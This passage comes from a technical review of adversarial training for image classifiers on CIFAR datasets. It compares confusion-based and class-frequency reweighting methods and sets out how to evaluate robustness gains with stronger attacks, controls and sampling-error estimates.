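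Reweighting seems to make the mismatch worse. Jin and colleagues compared how the ten classes ranked on training and test images, before and after fine-tuning. The two rankings agreed less after fine-tuning with FRL or FAAL, and they agreed more after fine-tuning with the spectral penalty than after either of those methods. Memorisation is a plausible reason. If a network reduces its training errors on a heavily weighted class by memorising the images, the class will look strong in training and lose its extra weight without having become more robust on new images.

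This is a good argument against trusting training errors, but it is not specific to weighting whole classes. The spectral penalty also takes its confusion matrix from training images, and Jin and colleagues say they did not design it to remove the mismatch. Xu and colleagues' original version of FRL sets its weights using 300 held-out images per class, so the criticism applies less to it.

When the measurement is made probably matters too. DAFA measures class similarities once, after 70 of 110 epochs. Robust overfitting usually starts after the learning rate first drops, which happens at epoch 100, so the network has probably memorised few training images by epoch 70. Choosing any epoch from 50 to 90 changed worst-class accuracy by only 0.1 points. CODAT instead recomputes its weights for every batch until training ends. Its estimates are noisy even before memorisation sets in, because a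 batch of 128 images contains only about 13 per class.

A designer who wants to keep updating the weights should therefore set some images aside. With 300 images per class, a robust accuracy of 20% has a standard error of 2.3 points. That is precise enough to show that cat is weaker than automobile, but often not to show which of two weak classes is weaker. Averaging the measurements over several epochs would reduce the error from fluctuations in the network, but not the error from having so few images.

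## Training on rare and common classes together

In many real datasets, a few classes have most of the examples. Researchers usually study such long-tailed data with CIFAR10-LT, a version of CIFAR-10 with training images removed to make the classes unequal in size and the test set left balanced. At the usual imbalance ratio of 50, each class has about 65% as many training images as the class before it. There are 5,000 airplanes, 3,237 automobiles and 1,357 cats, but only 154 ships and 100 trucks.

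### Why confusion becomes one-sided

On balanced data, a network often confuses two similar classes at roughly the same rate in both directions. When one class is much more common, the total loss falls if the network misclassifies some rare images to correctly classify a few per cent more of the common ones, so training moves the boundary towards the rare class.

Suppose each input is a single number, normally distributed around −3 for one class and 3 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who can shift every input by 1 in effect moves the centres to −2 and 2. If the classes are equally common, the best boundary under attack is at zero, and the attacker causes errors on 2.3% of each class. If the class at −3 has 50 times as many examples, the best boundary moves to $\ln 50 / (2 \times 2) = 0.98$. The attacker then causes errors on 15.3% of the rare class and 0.15% of the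 common one.

Adversarial training worsens the effect of class imbalance. Without an attack, the boundary would move only to $\ln 50/(2 \times 3) = 0.65$, because class frequency matters less when the classes are further apart. In this example, adversarial training raises the rare class's error on clean images from 0.9% to 2.2%. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, also conclude from a theoretical analysis that adversarial training harms rare classes more than ordinary training does.

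Li, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training*, tracked a ResNet-18's predictions for attacked images during training. The predictions were spread evenly over the classes on CIFAR-10, but most were common classes on CIFAR10-LT. Some of that skew reflects the training data, since airplanes and automobiles make up 59% of the CIFAR10-LT training images. On the balanced test set, which gives clearer evidence, Zhao and colleagues found that a ResNet trained with TRADES on CIFAR10-LT correctly classified only 16.7% of attacked images from the eight rarer classes. Their averages imply 84.0% for the two most common classes.

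### Correcting for class frequency

The simplest correction adds the logarithm of each class's size to its logit during training. If class $k$ has $n_k$ training images, the loss becomes

$$L = -\log \frac{n_y\, e^{z_y}}{\sum_k n_k\, e^{z_k}}.$$

If a truck image has equal logits for truck and airplane and negligible ones for the other classes, ordinary cross-entropy is 0.69, but this loss is 3.93. It falls back to 0.69 only when the truck logit exceeds the airplane logit by $\ln 50 = 3.9$. At test time the network uses its plain logits, so the extra lead offsets the bias towards airplane.

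*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (Yue, Mou and colleagues, 2024) added only this correction to standard adversarial training. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10-LT, clean accuracy rose from 54.9% to 70.2%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 26.8% to 29.5%. This matched RoBal, an older method with three further components, and took about half the training time. With other training settings, adding randomly chosen image transformations, such as rotations and colour changes, raised AutoAttack accuracy from 31.8% to 34.2%.

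Class size only partly explains how robust each class is. In these experiments, cat remained the least robust class, although it has more training images than six of the others.

RobustLT, which Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Taming the Long Tail*, changes the training budgets instead. Writing $r_y = \sqrt{\ln(n_{\max}/n_y)}$, where $n_{\max}$ is the size of the largest class, and $\bar r$ for the average of $r_y$ over all training images, the budget for class $y$ is

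$$\epsilon_y = \Big(1 - \alpha + \alpha\,\frac{r_y}{\bar r}\Big)\,\epsilon.$$

With α = 0.3, the setting for CIFAR10-LT, this gives budgets of 5.6/255 for airplanes, 8.0/255 for automobiles and 12.9/255 for trucks. As with DAFA's budgets, the larger budget for trucks pushes the boundary back towards the other classes. RobustLT also raises all budgets gradually from zero. In most of the CIFAR10-LT runs, it does this over the first 80% of training.

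Li, Xu and Zhang tried to steer the attack away from the common classes. Their method, REAT, counts how many attacked images the network assigned to each class in the previous epoch and multiplies the attack's loss by a class weight based on that count. In the published formula, the weight scales an image's whole loss, which would leave PGD's steps unchanged. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 31.15% to 31.68%, with standard errors of 0.49 and 0.33 points.

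### How CGRm works

CGRm (confusion-geometry rebalancing), the method of Zhao and colleagues, adds measured confusion to the frequency correction and RobustLT's budgets. When it builds on TRADES, its loss has three parts: frequency-corrected cross-entropy on the clean image, the TRADES divergence with a separate strength for each class, and a margin penalty on selected pairs of classes. Every ten epochs, the training program updates the class strengths and the list of pairs:

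1. It attacks a subset of the training images and records each class's robust accuracy, the confusion matrix and the average features of each class's attacked images.
2. It gives each class a score, which is the class's robust error plus any shortfall from the mean robust accuracy. It divides the scores by their average and smooths them over time.
3. It turns the scores into a loss weight $w_y$ and a divergence strength $\beta_y$ for each class.
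4. It builds a directed graph of confusions, keeps the three strongest edges from each source class, rescales the remaining edges to an average of one and blends them with the previous graph.

In the earlier three-class example, robust accuracies of 0.40 for cat, 0.65 for dog and 0.80 for truck give scores of 1.79, 0.77 and 0.44, and loss weights of 1.40, 0.88 and 0.72. Because the scores average one, the formulas for $w_y$ and $\beta_y$ give the same multipliers unless a class reaches one of the upper limits, although Zhao and colleagues describe the two as independent factors. The loss multiplies $w_y$ by $\beta_y$, so the divergence counts 1.95 times as much as in plain TRADES for a cat image and 0.52 times as much for a truck image. Neither factor depends on which other classes a class's images are mistaken for.

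That information enters through the graph. The edge from class $i$ to class $j$ is

$$G_{ij} = P_{ij}\,\sqrt{\frac{n_j}{n_{\max}}}\;\frac{1}{\|\hat m_i - \hat m_j\|_2},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the confusion matrix's entry for the pair, as before, and $\hat m_i$ is the average of the features of class $i$'s attacked images, scaled to length one. An edge is therefore strong if the confusion is frequent, the wrong class is common and the two classes are close in feature space.

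The next table shows the calculation for two edges from the ship class, using CIFAR10-LT's class sizes and invented values for the confusion and the distance.

| | Ship to airplane | Ship to truck |
|---|---|---|
| Training images of the wrong class | 5,000 | 100 |
| Share of attacked ships | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Factor for how common the class is | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Distance between average features | 0.8 | 0.5 |
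| Edge | 0.375 | 0.057 |

The factor for class size makes the airplane edge 6.6 times as strong as the truck edge. Without it, the truck edge would be 0.40, slightly stronger than the airplane edge.

The margin penalty has the same form as the one for handwritten letters, with the edges as pair weights. CGRm applies it to the logits of attacked images, requires the same lead for every pair and multiplies the sum over pairs by $w_y$. Suppose the required lead is 1 and an attacked ship image has logits of 2 for ship, 2.5 for airplane and 1.5 for truck. The ship logit falls short of this lead by 1.5 over airplane and by 0.5 over truck. When each shortfall is multiplied by its edge, airplane accounts for 95% of the penalty from these two classes.

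The graph is least reliable for the rare classes it is meant to help. If the monitored subset contained 20 trucks, a measured confusion of 0.30 would have a standard error of 0.10. The network may also have memorised the few trucks, in which case the matrix understates how often it misclassifies new ones. Smoothing reduces the sampling noise but does not correct this bias.

### Results on CIFAR10-LT

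Zhao and colleagues tested CGRm on a WideResNet with 20-step PGD and AutoAttack. "Rarer eight" is the average over all classes except the two most common. DAFA was designed for balanced data.

| Training | PGD, all classes | PGD, rarer eight | AutoAttack, all classes | AutoAttack, rarer eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 32.42% | 19.09% | 30.78% | 17.29% |
| TRADES with RobustLT | 33.60% | 21.00% | 31.22% | 18.44% |
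| TRADES with DAFA | 33.54% | 22.94% | 31.22% | 20.66% |
| TRADES with CGRm | 35.81% | 25.16% | 32.24% | 22.65% |
| RoBal | 34.62% | 25.77% | 32.29% | 24.53% |

On the rarer classes, CGRm's gain over TRADES falls only slightly, from 6.1 points under PGD to 5.4 under AutoAttack. Over all classes, it falls from 3.4 points to 1.5.

RoBal does slightly better than this version of CGRm under AutoAttack, and almost two points better on the rarer classes. Zhao and colleagues describe RoBal's correction as estimated from confusion patterns, but Yue and colleagues, who ran RoBal's published code, describe it as a fixed function of class sizes. If Yue and colleagues are right, a method that ignores which classes the model mistakes for which did at least as well as this version of CGRm. CGRm does better than RoBal when built on standard adversarial training (33.01% over all classes) or on adversarial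 weight perturbation (37.37%).

Zhao and colleagues omit a stronger baseline from their comparison. Zhang, Guo and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 at the same imbalance ratio with the frequency correction and image augmentation, and measured 34.57% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding RobustLT raised this to 37.49%, about the same as CGRm's best result. Some of the baselines that Zhao and colleagues included also look weak. They list REAT at 31.41% under PGD for a ResNet-18, whereas Li, Xu and Zhang reported 36.20%.

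A few of the baseline figures cannot be right. For a ResNet trained with TRADES and RobustLT, Zhao and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 56.44% over all ten classes and 44.01% over the eight rarer ones, which would require an average of 106% on the other two. Their WideResNet with standard adversarial training has an accuracy of 28.90% under AutoAttack and 26.86% under PGD, although AutoAttack is the stronger attack and should give the lower accuracy.

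### What the pair margin adds

Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of CGRm from a ResNet trained with TRADES. They do not list RobustLT's budgets among the removed parts, so every row except plain TRADES probably includes those budgets. The last column is calculated from the previous two.

| Training | Clean, all | PGD, all | PGD, rarer eight | PGD, two most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TRADES | 54.48% | 30.13% | 16.66% | 84.0% |
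| Frequency correction only | 64.60% | 32.96% | 22.31% | 75.6% |
| CGRm without frequency correction | 56.10% | 32.38% | 20.49% | 79.9% |
| CGRm without loss weights | 68.27% | 34.78% | 25.04% | 73.7% |
| CGRm without class-wise divergence strength | 67.78% | 34.47% | 24.96% | 72.5% |
| CGRm without pair margin | 67.92% | 35.41% | 24.61% | 78.6% |
| Complete CGRm | 68.29% | 34.92% | 27.06% | 66.4% |

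Most of the gain in clean accuracy comes from the frequency correction. Without it, the complete method's clean accuracy drops from 68.29% to 56.10%, 1.6 points above plain TRADES. Removing the loss weights has almost the same effect on robust accuracy as removing the class-wise divergence strength, which would be expected if the two are nearly the same multiplier.

The pair margin raises robust accuracy on the rarer eight classes from 24.61% to 27.06% and lowers it over all classes from 35.41% to 34.92%. The overall drop is small because the rarer eight classes gain 19.6 points in total, which offsets most of the 24.5 points lost by the two most common classes, about 12 each. Some users would accept this trade because the common classes remain far more robust than the rare ones.

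CGRm adds 10.4 points to TRADES on the rarer classes, and the margin contributes 2.45 of them, about a quarter. The rest comes from parts that use only class sizes and class accuracies. The margin's gain may not depend on measured confusion either, because the graph also favours common classes as targets. A control that builds the graph from class sizes alone would help test this.

A stronger frequency correction, which multiplies the logarithms of the class sizes by a number above one, would also favour rare classes at the expense of common ones, and it requires no periodic attack. Yue and colleagues found that robust accuracy over all classes peaked at a multiplier of one on CIFAR10-LT, so a larger multiplier would lower average robust accuracy too. The pair margin would be worth its extra complexity if it made the rare classes more robust for the same drop in the average.

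### MCAT: even spacing instead of measured confusion

*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026) presents MCAT, a method that does not use a confusion matrix. One part of MCAT is a penalty that pushes the class prototypes towards equal lengths and equal angles, to keep common classes from crowding the rare ones together. CGRm, by contrast, requires extra separation only for the class pairs in its graph.

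The other part restricts the training attack, which maximises

$$L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big) - \lambda\, d_y\big(g(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $d_y$ measures how far the attacked image's features lie from those typical of its class. When the training set has few trucks, an unrestricted attack might produce features that no real truck has, and training would then put the boundary in the wrong place. To compute $d_y$, the method uses a small generator network for each class to turn random numbers into feature vectors, then searches for the generated vector nearest to the attacked image's features.

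The generators' training objective, as printed, is flawed because it pairs random numbers with unrelated images. The best output is therefore always the class's average feature, and $d_y$ would be the squared distance from that average. The trained generators' outputs may vary more than this, since robust accuracy improved when the search for the nearest vector took more steps.

Xian and colleagues tested both parts on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100. The table gives averages in which every class counts equally.

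| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40.6% | 17.3% |
| With restricted attack | 42.1% | 19.4% |
| With evenly spaced prototypes | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| With both | 51.8% | 27.4% |

Together, the two parts add 10.1 points under AutoAttack, well above the 6.6-point sum of their separate gains. Xian and colleagues do not explain the difference. The final score is also surprisingly high for this long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, which has only about 11,000 images. Wu and colleagues' soft-label method, ADR, reached 26.87% with a ResNet-18 trained on all 50,000 images.

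These results cannot be compared with CGRm's because Zhao and colleagues used an imbalance ratio of 10 for CIFAR-100-LT, and because scores for shared baselines differ between papers. At a ratio of 10, Xian and colleagues list a score of 31.8% for RoBal over all test images under AutoAttack, while Li, Xu and Zhang measured 16.9%.

In Xian and colleagues' own tests, standard adversarial training with the frequency correction scored 22.8% under AutoAttack, one percentage point more than evenly spaced prototypes alone. Even spacing may therefore have much the same effect as correcting for class sizes. Adding the prototype penalty and CGRm's pair margin separately to a frequency-corrected TRADES network on CIFAR10-LT would show whether either improves robustness further. Comparing the two results would show whether choosing particular pairs works better than spacing all classes evenly.

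## Testing whether a gain is real

Most reported gains from confusion-based training are only a few points of robust accuracy. A weak attack, an unrelated change to the training recipe, or chance can produce a difference of that size, so a designer has to rule these out before attributing the gain to the confusion pattern.

### How a defence can mislead the attack

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients no longer lead an attack to adversarial examples that still exist. Measured robust accuracy then rises, although the decision boundaries may be as close to the images as before.

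A clear case is GAIRAT, the training method introduced in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020). It counts how many PGD steps an attack needs before the network misclassifies a training image, and gives more weight in the loss to images that need few steps. GAIRAT does not use class relations, but it reweights the loss, as many confusion-based methods do. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* includes these results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

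| Attack | Standard adversarial training | GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|
| 20-step PGD | 46.70% | 54.85% |
| 100-step PGD | 45.73% | 52.68% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 48.62% | 40.73% |
| FAB | 47.67% | 37.11% |
| AutoAttack | 46.90% | 35.90% |

GAIRAT looks 8 points more robust than standard training under 20-step PGD, but it is 11 points less robust under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure for the standard network is doubtful, as noted earlier, but GAIRAT is also less robust under Carlini–Wagner and FAB.

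Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) exposed the problem in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* by multiplying the network's logits by ten while computing the attack. This scaling changes no prediction, but it lowered GAIRAT's accuracy under 20-step PGD from the published 53.76% to 43.89%. The same scaling weakened the attack against a standard network, whose accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61%. Increasing the attack to 200 small PGD steps barely reduced GAIRAT's accuracy.

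Flat probabilities probably explain the result, as they may for Wang and Zhang's network, because they spread an untargeted attack's pull over many classes. Suppose a network gives a cat image probabilities of 25% for cat, 15% for dog and 7.5% for each of the other eight classes. Dog then has 20% of the pull and every other wrong class has 10%. Multiplying the logits by ten raises dog's share to over 99%. GAIRAT may produce such flat probabilities because it gives little weight to images far from a boundary, so training does little to widen the correct class's lead on those images.

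Methods that reweight logits or class pairs can have the same effect more directly. If training pushes the dog logit down until it is level with the others, a cross-entropy attack loses its best clue to the nearest boundary, which may not have moved. SPAT's 7.5-point drop from PGD to Carlini–Wagner fits this explanation. A margin-based attack lowers

$$z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j,$$

so it follows the leading wrong class alone, however small that class's lead over the other wrong classes. A targeted attack does not depend on the ranking at all, because the attacker supplies the class.

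### Attacks to run

AutoAttack is the minimum test, because it includes both targeted attacks and a loss that ignores the scale of the logits. It is usually enough for ordinary adversarially trained networks. RobustBench lists 11 CIFAR-10 models that researchers also tested with an additional multi-targeted attack, which lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.13 points. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) found that an attack that targets the wrong classes and keeps the best result matches AutoAttack.

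A confusion-based method still needs to be tested with attacks on every wrong class. AutoAttack's targeted attacks cover only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, which leaves out 90 of the 99 wrong classes in CIFAR-100. A method that lowers the logits of confused classes could push a class out of those nine even though an attack can still make the model predict it.

The tester also needs an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. If the method adds a step to classification, the attack should include that step, or an approximation if the step blocks gradients. If the method changes only the training loss, the tester can use that loss as the attack's objective. The tester can also run the defended network on adversarial examples made for the unmodified network.

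RobustBench's records for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 show why this matters. MeanSparse adds an operation that suppresses small variations in a trained network's features. Another defence adds a block based on differential equations. The table compares each modified network with the one it was built on.

| Modification and dataset | Original network | Modified, AutoAttack | Modified, strongest known attack |
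|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential-equation block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All four modifications seemed to improve robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.0 to 4.7 points, but the modified networks were all less robust than the originals. Bunzel's figure of 75.3% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model is the first of these AutoAttack scores, so the model's robust accuracy is at most 73.1%.

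### Did the errors disappear or move?

Robust accuracy can stay the same while the errors move to other classes. To check for this, the tester should attack both networks on the same held-out images, with the same attack and budget, and subtract one confusion matrix from the other.

Suppose the share of attacked cats classified as dogs falls from 0.25 to 0.13, while the share classified correctly rises from 0.26 to 0.30. The rise in correct classifications accounts for only a third of the reduction, and the other two thirds moved to other wrong classes, such as frog and deer. If the network also mistakes more dogs for cats than before, training may simply have shifted the boundary between the two classes.

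Jin and colleagues published confusion matrices for a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES and for one trained with their spectral penalty. The second matrix looks more even, and worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack is 12 points higher. But average accuracy is only 0.9 points higher, so the total number of errors fell by less than 2%. This is a good result for a method meant to help the weakest class, but if the method were meant to separate confused classes, it would mean that almost all the errors had moved elsewhere in the matrix.

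The tester should also compare confusion matrices built from targeted attacks. If untargeted attacks cause fewer cats to be classified as dogs, but attacks targeting the dog class succeed on cats as often as before, the method has changed which class untargeted attacks tend to produce without making the cat-dog boundary harder to reach.

### Controls for the confusion pattern

A new method usually changes several things at once, so a comparison with plain TRADES cannot show whether the class relations helped. Each of the following controls keeps most of the method and removes one possible explanation for the gain.

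| Control | What it keeps | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled class relations | The sizes of the weights in each row | Whether it matters which classes the weights refer to |
| Uniform weights | The total strength of the added term | Whether uneven weights help at all |
| Baseline with equal computation | The number of gradient computations | Whether longer training explains the gain |
| Weight averaging in both networks | The averaging procedure | Whether averaging explains the gain |

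The shuffle should rearrange the wrong-class values within each row. Swapping whole rows would also change how much weight each class receives, so the result would mix two effects. A random shuffle can still leave much of the similarity in place. Five of the nine wrong classes for a cat are animals, so the value for dog has a 56% chance of landing on an animal. The tester can use several shuffles or move the largest values to dissimilar classes.

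If uniform weights do as well as the measured ones, the gain comes from a stronger penalty in general. For example, CGRm kept about three quarters of its gain on rare classes without the pair margin.

Equal computation matters because longer training can produce a gain by itself. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the same network for 6,000 epochs instead of 2,000 raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.3% to 72.5%. The tester should count gradient computations rather than epochs. For example, a method that ends each epoch with a ten-step attack on 5,000 held-out images, to update its confusion matrix, needs about 10% more computation than training on the other 45,000 images alone. On a small dataset, extra epochs may cause robust overfitting, so the baseline should also be evaluated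 at its best checkpoint.

Weight averaging also improves robustness by itself, as the ADR experiments showed, so a method with averaging needs a baseline with averaging.

### Sampling error

If a network correctly classifies a share $p$ of $n$ attacked images, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

| Measurement | Images | Share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole CIFAR-10 test set | 10,000 | 50% | 0.5 points |
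| One CIFAR-10 class | 1,000 | 40% | 1.5 points |
| One CIFAR-100 class | 100 | 25% | 4.3 points |
| One confusion-matrix entry | 100 | 10% | 3.0 points |

If a confusion matrix entry of 0.10 is estimated from 100 images, the true value could easily be 0.05 or 0.15. Jin and colleagues report that worst-class accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet rose from 0% to 4%, but with 50 test images per class, that is a difference of two images.

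Testing two networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because only the images on which they disagree matter. If only network A is right on 600 of the 10,000 test images and only network B is right on 500, A leads by 1.0 point, with a standard error of 0.33 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of about 0.7 points. Authors rarely publish the image-by-image results that this calculation requires.

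Comparing scores from different test images requires more caution. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a fixed quarter of the test images to save computation, and its scores were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's, a difference as large as some of the gains in this field.

### Choosing the worst class after the test

The lowest of several noisy measurements tends to be too low. If all ten CIFAR-10 classes had a true robust accuracy of 50%, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 47.6%. For 100 classes with a true accuracy of 25% and 100 test images each, the lowest would average about 15%.

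The bias is small when one class is clearly the weakest, as cat often is. It grows as the classes become more equal, so it partly hides the success of methods that equalise them. A tester can avoid it by using half of the images to identify the worst class and the other half to measure that class's accuracy. It is also useful to report the accuracy of cat for every network, since the choice of class then does not depend on the results.

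Choosing the best checkpoint or setting by its worst-class test score biases that score upward, because the choice favours lucky results. The choice should be based on held-out images instead, and there must be enough of them. Wu, Song and colleagues describe an influential training recipe that sets aside 1,024 images for choosing a checkpoint. With that many images, the standard error is 1.4 points for an overall accuracy of 70%, but about 5 points for a single class with 40% accuracy.

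### Repeated training runs

The standard errors above account only for the choice of test images. Two training runs of the same method also give different networks, because each run starts from random weights and processes the images in random order. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a spread of 0.2 points under AutoAttack and 0.8 points on clean images for one method on CIFAR-100. Worst-class accuracy can vary much more, as it did in the FAIR-TAT experiments.

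If runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between one run of each method has a standard error of 0.7 points. Averaging five runs of each reduces it to 0.3, which is enough to detect a gain of one point. Each run should have its own confusion matrix, because sharing one would hide any variation in which class pairs the method selects.

### Certified robustness by class

Attacks can show that a network is vulnerable, but their failure does not prove it robust. *GF-Score* tries to measure the robustness of each class without an attack. For an image of class $y$ it computes

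$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big(p_y - \max_{j \neq y} p_j,\; 0\Big),$$

which is meant to be a lower limit on the Euclidean length of any perturbation that changes the prediction. A cat image with probabilities of 0.70 for cat and 0.20 for dog scores 0.63. The method averages these scores over the images of each class, then summarises the differences between classes. Its summaries include the lowest class score, the gap between the highest and lowest, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when all classes score the same.

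The conclusion depends on how inequality is measured. The more robust CIFAR-10 models tend to be less equal when judged by the gap. But the five models with the highest average scores are also the five most equal when judged by the Gini coefficient, which measures differences between class scores relative to the average score. The gap is also hard to estimate. With 1,000 images per class, the paper's 95% error bound is 0.069 for each class score and 0.138 for the gap. Three of the 17 models have gaps smaller than this bound.

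A more basic problem is that the guarantee depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling all the logits changes no prediction, so it cannot change the perturbation an attacker needs, yet it raises the cat image's score from 0.63 to 1.05. With large enough logits, every correctly classified image would score close to 1.25, however near it was to a boundary. *GF-Score* sets the scale by choosing the temperature at which the models' scores best match the order of their clean accuracies. This may improve the ranking of models, but a score based on confidence still does not prove robustness.

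The score is therefore more useful for comparing classes within one network than for judging a defence. Soft labels, for example, could lower it simply by making the network less confident. Certificates from randomised smoothing avoid this problem because they don't depend on the classifier's confidence.

### What produces the best current results

The top entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. A vision transformer by Wu, Song and colleagues, which is not on the leaderboard, reached 74.97% and 95.76%. Both groups used TRADES, uniform label smoothing and tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images, and neither used class confusion patterns.

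Wu, Song and colleagues also varied parts of their recipe. The first row below gives accuracy under 40-step PGD, and the others under AutoAttack.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images as 90% of the training mix | 56.9% | 73.8% |
| Larger network | 71.3% | 72.2% |
| Three times as many epochs | 71.3% | 72.5% |
| Larger network and five times as many epochs | 71.3% | 75.0% |
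| Uniform label smoothing | 70.5% | 71.1% |

Training data made by far the largest difference. On RobustBench, the best CIFAR-10 model trained without extra or synthetic images has a robust accuracy of 58.1%, more than 15 points below the top entry, though the two models also differ in size.

The pattern on ImageNet is similar at a budget of 4/255. The 30 models that Bunzel examined average 46.7% under AutoAttack. The best published result appears to be 71.0%, from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which is 11.4 points above the previous record. The model was a very large vision transformer trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion web images.

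Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human robustness on CIFAR-10 with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ computing operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network used. A loss that added one point of robust accuracy without extra computation would therefore be valuable, if the gain held in large networks trained on plenty of data.

Few confusion-based methods have passed that test. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a WideResNet-28-10 that its developers had trained with a million synthetic images. Worst-class accuracy rose from 33.8% to 36.3%, while average accuracy barely changed (61.0% to 61.1%). The 2.5-point worst-class gain is much smaller than the 13 points they obtained on a plain TRADES network, and is only 1.2 standard errors, assuming the two measurements are independent. Comparing the networks image by image, over several fine-tuning runs, would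 show whether the gain is more than chance.
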